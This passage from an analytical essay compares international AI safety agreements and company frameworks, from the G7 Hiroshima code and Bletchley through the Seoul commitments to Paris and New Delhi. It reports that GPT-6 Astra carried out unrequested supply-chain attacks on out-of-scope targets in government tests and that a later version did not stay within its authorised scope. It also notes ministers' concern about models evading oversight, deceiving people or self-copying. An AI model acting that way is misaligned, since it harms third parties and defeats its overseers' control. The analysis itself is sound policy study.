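That code is the strongest rival to Bletchley. The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, to deal with the opportunities and risks of generative AI. On 30 October, two days before Bletchley, they issued a joint statement, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) gives that date for all three. (Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day, but that was domestic law.)

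*G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (Crouse, 2023) explains that the G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and that the EU also takes part. All eight also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Sunak's government had therefore already agreed to an international text on the most advanced AI on the Monday of the week he announced the "first ever" one.

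Both G7 documents address organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models. These are mainly companies, although the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* also mention universities, civil society and public bodies. Neither document uses the word "frontier". The principles cover eleven points briefly, and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out a more detailed action for each. Eight of the eleven points have a counterpart in the White House pledges.

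| Action in the code | What organisations should do | White House counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risks during development | Test internally and with outsiders, at several stages, and reduce the risks they find | Testing before release |
| 2. Risks after release | Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse | Outside reports of vulnerabilities |
| 3. Public reporting | Publish a transparency report for each significant new release | Public reporting |
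| 4. Information sharing | Share evaluation reports and incidents with industry, governments and researchers | Information sharing |
| 5. Governance | Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk | None |
| 6. Security | Protect weights, algorithms, servers and data | Protection of weights |
| 7. Labelling | Develop watermarks or similar tools where feasible | Watermarks |
| 8. Research | Invest in ways to reduce social, safety and security risks | Research on social risks |
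| 9. Global challenges | Build AI that helps with climate, health and education | AI for major problems |
| 10. Standards | Help to develop international technical standards | None |
| 11. Data | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

The first action is the most relevant to severe risks. Under it, organisations should consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure. They should also consider models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that could set off a chain reaction across a whole city. The Bletchley Declaration's list of risks is shorter and vaguer.

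The G7 code says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", which is close to a prohibition. The Bletchley Declaration has nothing comparable. But the code is voluntary guidance while governments work out more lasting rules, and the G7 did not set a risk threshold or name anyone to judge which risks are substantial.

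Most of this is advice to other people, so it fails the promise test. In a few places in the code, organisations "commit" to something, although none had signed it. The G7 leaders could only call on developers to commit to applying the code, as they did in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023).

The G7 governments made one promise of their own, which was to develop proposals, with the OECD and others, for tools to monitor whether organisations carry out the code's actions. The promise is modest, but it concerns the governments' own conduct and the most advanced AI, and outsiders can tell whether they kept it. The G7 texts therefore meet the criteria for subject and promise.

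### How companies report on the code

The G7 kept that promise about fifteen months later. Its *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024) describes how the OECD worked, at the G7's request, on ways to monitor voluntary use of the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a questionnaire in 2024, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's timeline, *Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened to all on 7 February 2025. Organisations describe how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

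*A milestone in international AI transparency*, from the OECD, introduced the first batch of reports, which came from 19 organisations. The first round eventually produced 25 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part. The OECD's analysis that September found many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*). This finding is weak evidence of what the organisations actually do, because the OECD does not review or verify their answers before publishing them. The OECD also warns that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code.

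In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, which also covers agents and has different questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to report, according to OECD (2026).

By 30 November 2026 the new round had produced 35 reports, 31 of them dated 2 October. Ten came from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. The reporting organisations included Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged in May were among the 35. Mistral AI, the French developer of general-purpose models, had pledged but was not included. Neither round includes an organisation from China, and none is listed under the United Kingdom or Italy, although both are G7 members.

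In a press release, the OECD (2026) calls this the "only global framework" through which companies report on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Any organisation may file a report, so "global" is fair in its wider sense, but the extra reports add little for frontier safety. A school, for example, can report sensibly on how its pupils use a chatbot, but not on whether the underlying model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

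Japan also gathered a Friends Group of governments that support the process, which had 66 countries and regions by March 2026. The group started in May 2024, too late to affect which text came first.

### The candidates in date order

| Date | Text or event | Reach | Subject | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD principles | Fails: no China | Fails: AI in general | Passes |
| June 2019 | G20 principles | Passes on the narrower reading | Fails: AI in general | Barely passes |
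| November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation | Passes on the wider reading | Fails: AI in general | Passes weakly |
| 18 July 2023 | Security Council meeting | No endorsers | Passes | Fails: no text |
| 21 July 2023 | White House pledges | Fails: one government | Passes | Passes |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima texts | Fails: 7 states and the EU, without China | Passes | Passes: propose ways to monitor the code |
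| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Passes on the narrower reading | Passes | Passes weakly |

The broadest press claims are wrong, because the OECD had principles on AI, including one on safety, more than four years before Bletchley. Silicon UK and Stacey and Milmo called the declaration the first international text on AI, and Belga News Agency called it the first on AI's safe development. The OECD text is a recommendation rather than a declaration, but a month after the OECD adopted it, the G20 leaders welcomed nearly identical principles in a summit declaration, with the United States and China both taking part.

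UNESCO's recommendation is the main counterexample to the Chartered Institute's description of the Bletchley Declaration as the "first global statement on AI safety". The recommendation includes a principle on safety and has the backing of 193 member states, so the description is wrong if "global" means nearly every country and "safety" means avoiding harm of any kind. It is accurate only if "safety" refers to severe risks from frontier models and "global" refers to an agreement that includes both leading AI powers.

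The Security Council meeting does not contradict any claim that the declaration was the first international agreement or joint statement, because the members adopted nothing. The White House pledges do not contradict these claims either, because the claims are only about international firsts. But more than three months before Bletchley, companies had promised to test their most powerful models, so the declaration was not the first frontier safety commitment overall.

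The earlier G7 texts are the strongest evidence against claims that the Bletchley Declaration was the first. Sunak called it the first international statement on the nature of "all those risks", from social harms to a complete loss of control. He was wrong, because the G7 code had already listed risks for developers to test, including models that replicate themselves. The code discusses these risks only briefly and never mentions loss of control by name, but the Declaration also covers frontier risks in a single paragraph. ZDNET's phrase "first such multilateral agreement" is wrong too, because an agreement among seven states is multilateral, unless "such" means one that includes China.

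The UK government's longer claim holds up, because none of the earlier candidates had the American and Chinese governments agreeing on the risks of frontier AI specifically. The South China Morning Post was more precise than most headlines about what was new. It reported that a Chinese vice-minister had joined American and EU leaders, which it called a first for Western efforts on AI safety. "World-first" is defensible in this sense, though most readers would take it to mean more.

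Bletchley therefore counts as first, ahead of the G7's October 2023 text, only if a global agreement must include China. The G7 already included the United States, whose companies had built all five models that the White House named as the frontier in July 2023. But if that were enough to make an agreement global, the White House's purely American pledges would also qualify, and they came before both texts. An agreement about future models also has to take into account where those models might come from.

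Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* calls the G7's Comprehensive Framework the first policy package on human-centred AI that the group's leaders agreed on. This and the British claim can both be true, since the paper compares the framework only with the G7's own earlier work. G7 ministers endorsed the whole framework on 1 December 2023, so only its principles and code predate Bletchley.

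### Whether a promise to cooperate is a commitment

All of this assumes that the Bletchley Declaration is a commitment. The critics who called it vague could deny that, and Meyer described it as mostly a snapshot of what 28 countries understood about AI. The British government's publicity partly supports this view. Sunak called the declaration a "statement", and his government emphasised a "shared understanding" in its press release.

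On the other hand, the four sentences in which governments "resolve" to act are about their own future conduct. Sidley's lawyers read the declaration as a "collective commitment", but they slightly overstated it by finding a commitment to build risk-based policies. The governments said only that their agenda "will focus on" such policies. The UK government also used the word in 2024, when it recorded that New Zealand had "joined the commitment". This is weak evidence because the UK hosted the summit and chose the wording itself.

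A better argument is that people treat vague promises in other agreements as real commitments. Under Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties undertake to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith. Critics have complained for decades that the nuclear powers neglect this duty, a complaint that makes sense only if a promise to negotiate is a real promise. A government could likewise neglect the Bletchley promises, for instance by withdrawing all support for international safety research.

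The reply is more convincing than the criticism, because if vagueness disqualified a promise, several legally binding treaties would fail along with Bletchley. The critics are right that the signatories promised very little, which probably helps explain why the declaration came first. Meyer thought that the first text of its kind, if it was also a compromise between rivals, was bound to contain few firm commitments. Seven allied governments could agree on a list of weapons risks and a plan for monitoring, but when China, India and Saudi Arabia joined them, the larger group agreed only to cooperate.

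If the first global agreement has to contain a specific promise, it came after November 2023. The G7's monitoring plan would meet that standard, but its reach was too limited to count as global. The next candidate is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, in which 16 companies, rather than governments, made the promises.

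## The Seoul agreements and the companies' safety commitments

The AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 produced three main texts. On the first day, ten national leaders and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, and 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. China endorsed neither government text, although one of the 16 companies was Chinese.

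### What the leaders and ministers agreed

The leaders came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The same ten countries and the EU had joined the safety testing talks on the second day at Bletchley. Like the testing plan, the Seoul Declaration fails the reach test because it includes the United States but not China and covers about 11% of the world's population.

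The leaders promised little on frontier AI. In the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy it, and "note" the companies' commitments, which is weaker than welcoming them. They also support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and "strive to promote" cooperation between them.

More countries backed the second day's text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), than the first day's. Compared with the Bletchley endorsers, Brazil, China and Ireland are missing, and Mexico and New Zealand are new. The number of countries fell by only one from Bletchley, but their share of the world's population fell from about 61% to about 42%, mostly because China was absent. Ireland's absence matters least, since the EU's representative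 endorsed the statement.

Chinese officials, academics and companies took part in person, and China joined that day's discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). But China did not endorse the statement, so the statement fails the reach test on both readings.

The ministers went further than the governments at Bletchley, both in the risks they covered and in what they promised. They described two kinds of severe risk. A model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It could also evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. The second risk is close to the passage on AI systems reducing human control that governments had cut from the draft of the Bletchley Declaration. China's absence may have made this language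 easier to accept, though it isn't clear that China had objected to the draft.

The ministers also plan to share test data and best practices through their safety institutes, and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. The British government said in its press release that countries had "committed" to working with companies on safeguards against models that evade oversight, but the ministers only "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing such problems, including by working with developers.

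### The search for shared risk thresholds

The most ambitious promise in the ministerial statement is that the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. They also plan to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the next summit, in France.

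Shared thresholds would have prevented companies from gaining an advantage by choosing laxer ones. Suppose one company requires extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, while a rival requires them only once a model can do the same for a novel virus. The rival can release its model sooner and spend less on protection.

The ministers promised to work on proposals that might be considered later, but the press made the plan sound firmer. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 27 nations and the EU would "set red lines" and had committed to developing shared thresholds.

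Governments have not agreed on any such threshold since. The countries at the Paris summit of February 2025 adopted none, and neither did the leaders who called for control of frontier models in September 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra legal duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But that figure applies only in the EU and doesn't mark a level of danger that governments consider intolerable.

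### What the companies promised

The companies agreed to align their thresholds with any relevant international agreements their home governments had joined. Governments produced no thresholds, so each company has written its own.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the official text, has eight numbered paragraphs. They amount to six steps:

1. Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Companies should consider foreseeable misuse, how well their safeguards work, and the results of outside tests where appropriate.
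2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and monitor how close each model is.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting its weights from theft.
4. Decide in advance what to do when a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
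5. Keep improving these methods, and assign people and money to them.
6. Publish how the company does all this, and explain what part outsiders play.

The companies also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example from Meta's framework that shows how the steps fit together. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Under the Seoul commitments, Meta would test for the abilities this requires. If a model had them, Meta would add safeguards and judge the remaining risk. If that risk was still too high, Meta would not release the model.

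The fourth step is stronger than anything governments resolved to do at Bletchley. It is also stronger than the G7's Hiroshima code in one respect, because these companies made the promise themselves.

Companies have several ways around this commitment, though. Each company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may withhold information from the public if publishing would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree, although it should still share it with trusted actors such as its home government. In practice, a Chinese company would report to Beijing and an American one to Washington, and neither government has to tell the other. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly.

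The commitments also define frontier AI much as the Bletchley Declaration does, so a company whose best model is a year behind the most advanced models could argue that it has no frontier models to assess.

On the three scales for grading promises, the commitments score low on obligation because they are voluntary. They score moderately on precision because the fourth step describes fairly clear conduct but each company defines its own threshold. They score zero on delegation because no outside body has the authority to decide whether a company has broken them.

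Besides the six steps, the companies affirmed eight existing "best practices", which match the eight White House pledges of July 2023 almost one for one. Several American companies had already made nearly the same commitments in those pledges, but they were new for some of the Asian and Middle Eastern companies.

Outside testing was already proving difficult. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to give the UK's institute access to models before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so, according to a second Computer Weekly article from the Seoul summit. The first step's wording, "as appropriate", would not have given the institute a firm basis for insisting on access.

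### Which companies joined

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added more companies to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That brought the total to 20, the figure the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives.

| Home country | Joined in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
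| China | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| Republic of Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | Mistral AI | None |

Both American and Chinese developers joined, so the commitments pass the narrower reading of the reach test if the companies' home countries count. The list includes every leading American developer but omits Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best known. DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have made separate promises in China. A Carnegie article, recommended in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these promises mirror the Seoul commitments.

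### How many published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks that companies have published. An early, undated version lists 11, including a draft from xAI. It includes the trial version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, so it probably dates from soon after the Paris deadline. METR's later version adds Nvidia, which brings the total to 12 of the 20 companies, or 60%.

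Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance but did not publish a framework for severe risks, while Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. Ten of the original 16 companies had published a full framework.

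None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by the deadline, and neither had Mistral AI, the only French company. Mistral and Zhipu AI still had not published one 16 months later, when the Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in June 2026. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework, so it may have one that only officials can see, although it promised in Seoul to make one public.

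The deadline seems to have influenced some companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or as the Paris summit opened. But METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The Seoul summit therefore did not prompt the policy, though it may have encouraged Anthropic to keep it.

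After the deadline of 10 February 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded each company's policy in a "Seoul Commitment Tracker" (ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). It concluded that companies had fallen short of their promises, but gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity and deceptive models (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*).

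### What independent reviews found

Stelling and her co-authors at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (met to the highest possible standard), and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

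The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered evidence on nine companies under a broader set of 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblowing and military work as well as safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades. Two of the nine, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had never joined the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Safety-framework grade from the Future of Life Institute |
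|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not reviewed |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not reviewed |
| Amazon | 18% | Not reviewed |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not reviewed |
| Magic | 11% | Not reviewed |
| Naver | 10% | Not reviewed |
| Cohere | 8% | Not reviewed |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

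The median score of 18% is low, but the standard is deliberately high, drawing on methods that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. A more useful benchmark is 51%, the score a company would get by copying the best passage on each criterion from its rivals' frameworks. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing anything.

The companies scored lowest in areas that matter for the Seoul promises. The second step requires thresholds clear enough to tell whether a model has crossed them, but all 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. A company could state this as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, with a probability, but many use unmeasurable words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a position like a dedicated executive risk officer.

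Stelling and colleagues also describe xAI's draft framework, which contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. The Seoul commitments let companies revise their approach, but a threshold does little to limit a company that removes it after its own model has exceeded it.

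Both reviews have weaknesses. A company can score well even if it ignores its framework, or badly because its framework is short, even if it is cautious in practice. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, a connection SaferAI's researchers disclose. The Future of Life Institute relied partly on companies' own survey answers. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but a company could take safety seriously and still disagree with that statement.

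Among the companies without a framework, Zhipu AI, which had joined the commitments, and Alibaba, which had not, both received a D- from the institute for safety frameworks. Mistral, which had joined, and DeepSeek, which had not, both received an F. Four companies are too few to prove much, but joining alone seems to have changed very little for them.

Some governments have since passed laws on these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. This gives the published promises more force than they had under the Seoul agreements. It also gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises, because it is hard to fine a company for breaking a promise that says only what it "may" do.

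### Comparing risks with competitors' models

Another weakness directly affects the fourth step. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much their models add to the risk competitors' models already pose. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company might then weaken its own.

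If criminals can already get help from one model, withholding a second with the same abilities protects few people. But the method can lead all the companies to weaken their safeguards, and the total added risk may be large even if each decision adds little. For example, one company loosens a safeguard, a second matches it because the added risk looks small, and the first then uses the second as its new baseline.

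The Seoul wording does not clearly permit this. Under the second step, thresholds concern the severe risks "posed by a model or system", without adjusting for what others have released. A company could reply that competitors' models are among the "other relevant risk factors" that the commitments also allow it to use in defining thresholds. This reading seems strained, because a promise not to deploy a dangerous model means little if it lapses whenever someone else deploys one.

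### Anthropic's revised policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. This requirement was close to the fourth Seoul step. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

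According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so Anthropic argued that slowing down alone would mainly cause it to fall behind. A pause could even make the world less safe if the companies that stayed ahead were less careful.

This is a serious argument, but it applied equally in May 2024, when Anthropic joined the commitments despite having several strong competitors. The fourth step does not make the promise depend on other companies. Under the new policy, Anthropic could develop a model whose risks exceeded a threshold on the grounds that a rival was close behind, which is hard to reconcile with the substance of that promise.

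It is less clear whether this breaks the commitments. The companies said that their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" might evolve, and the no-deployment promise is in paragraph IV. They only had to explain any change publicly and give reasons, which Anthropic did. Read literally, the commitments let a company give up their most important promise as long as it announces this. The more natural reading is that companies may change how they keep risks below their thresholds but may not abandon that aim. No official body exists to decide between these readings.

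Although version 3.0 was weaker in some respects, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of those they graded. They credited it with outside reviews of its risk reports and checks on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures. Outsiders may learn more about a dangerous model than before, even though the company has more freedom to build it. One reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

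### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced the question with an actual model later that year. Its Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. The April 2025 version required safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. It also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with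 wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers was to have the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The Seoul commitments allow a company to release a model that crosses its own risk threshold, as OpenAI appears to have done with Astra, if safeguards keep the remaining risk below that threshold. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, checked the model against it, announced the result and restricted access. On the public record, its handling of Astra fits the first four steps better than Anthropic's revised policy does.

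But OpenAI also decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders could see that it had followed a procedure but had little way of checking its conclusion. The Future of Life Institute had reported in July that the company's leadership could override its internal safety advisory group, and OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents.

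The UK's AI Security Institute provided some independent evidence on 28 September from simulated tests of a pre-release version of Astra. OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) were switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software it relies on. Nobody had asked for this attack, and the targets were outside the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

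The result shows how much depended on the safeguards, but because the classifiers were off, it does not show that the released version was this dangerous. It also raises a problem that restricting access cannot fully solve, since such a model may attack something even when a trusted user gives it a harmless task.

OpenAI soon went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving its planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The last part of the fourth step calls for this kind of decision. But a company also has commercial reasons not to sell a model that exceeds its limits, so the decision is not good evidence that the Seoul promise restrained OpenAI.

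### The network of AI safety institutes

The British institute's work on Astra belongs to another project that governments began in Seoul. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), annexed to the leaders' declaration, the ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of coordinating AI safety research. They based this on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", and referred to the testing plan from Bletchley.

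Officials launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having endorsed the statement of intent. Germany and Italy had endorsed it but were not first members, and China did not join.

In their first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, the members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly to find out whether different laboratories would get the same results. Small differences in method affected the scores. This matters because a shared risk threshold would be useless if a model could pass in Tokyo and fail in London because the testers had worded their questions differently. A second exercise covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu,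 and a third, in 2025, covered agents.

The word "safety" then gradually disappeared from the names of these bodies. The UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the network's technical work fairly accurately, but it also reflects a change of priorities, particularly in Washington, where officials now preferred to talk about standards and national security.

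Members still test frontier models, though often separately. CAISI, a US government body, has evaluated the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, and compared it with earlier American and Chinese models. Z.ai joined the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu AI, but never published the framework it had promised, so CAISI's evaluation gave outsiders some of the information that the company did not. CAISI did this on its own authority, however. Neither the network nor the Seoul commitments gives anyone the right to demand access to a model that its developer keeps private.

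## The Paris and New Delhi summit declarations

Ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready by the next summit, and companies promised to publish safety frameworks by then. The closing statement from that summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, contains no thresholds. In it, governments "note" the companies' voluntary commitments without asking which companies had kept them. A year later, a much larger group endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not contain the word "safety".

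### The Paris statement

The Paris statement, which is a different text from the later Paris Call for AI safety and security, has six numbered paragraphs and applies only to civilian AI. The governments at the AI Action Summit set themselves six priorities:

- make AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensure that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
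- help innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- encourage uses of AI that are good for workers and labour markets
- make AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthen international cooperation on governance

Some of these aims came with specific projects. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support public-interest AI by helping with data, computing power and training. The governments also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

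The Paris statement covers safety in part of one paragraph. The governments praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, then promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Risks to information integrity, mostly false and misleading content, are the only risks the statement names, and AI much weaker than a frontier model can cause them. The statement therefore fails the subject test, though it contains promises on other subjects.

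Six days before the Paris summit opened, the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) asked member states' ambassadors to approve the statement's text in writing as a non-binding instrument ("NBI").

The Brussels Times and other outlets reported that 58 countries had signed. The French presidency's list has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so the correct figure at launch was 57. The list also has 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD and Hugging Face. Other countries joined within days. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 on 13 February, and TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) gave the same figure the next day.

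China endorsed the statement, but six of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration did not: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Without the United States, the statement fails the reach test on its narrower reading.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom stayed out

British officials gave more than one explanation for not signing the Paris declaration. The government cited the "national interest" (Agence Europe, *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*). A spokesperson complained that the text offered too little on global governance (HRD, *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*). Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie India essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, add that the UK thought the text did not go far enough on AI's effects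 on national security.

Vice President JD Vance gave the main statement of the American position in a speech at the summit. He wanted governments to talk more about AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation.

According to their public statements, the British government wanted the Paris declaration to include more on security and governance, while the American government wanted less regulation. But a year later the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention national security or global governance. If those gaps had been the real obstacle in Paris, they should have been a bigger one in New Delhi. The British government may have changed its mind, or it may not have wanted to sign a text that the United States had rejected, and its public statements don't show which.

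American participation in New Delhi is easier to explain. In Paris, governments referred to human rights and gender equality, and reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. None of this is in the New Delhi text, whose endorsers promise to respect "national sovereignty". *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech there and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

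### The New Delhi declaration

India organised the AI Impact Summit of February 2026 around seven pillars, which it called chakras. Each pillar had a working group, and in most of the declaration governments acknowledge what those groups produced. The table follows the official text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Pillar | Product | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
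| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note of it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | Take note of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices | Recognise its development |
| Science | Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note of it |
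| Access for social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge | Take note of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Take note of them |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Recognise that the principles "would guide us", and take note of the playbook |

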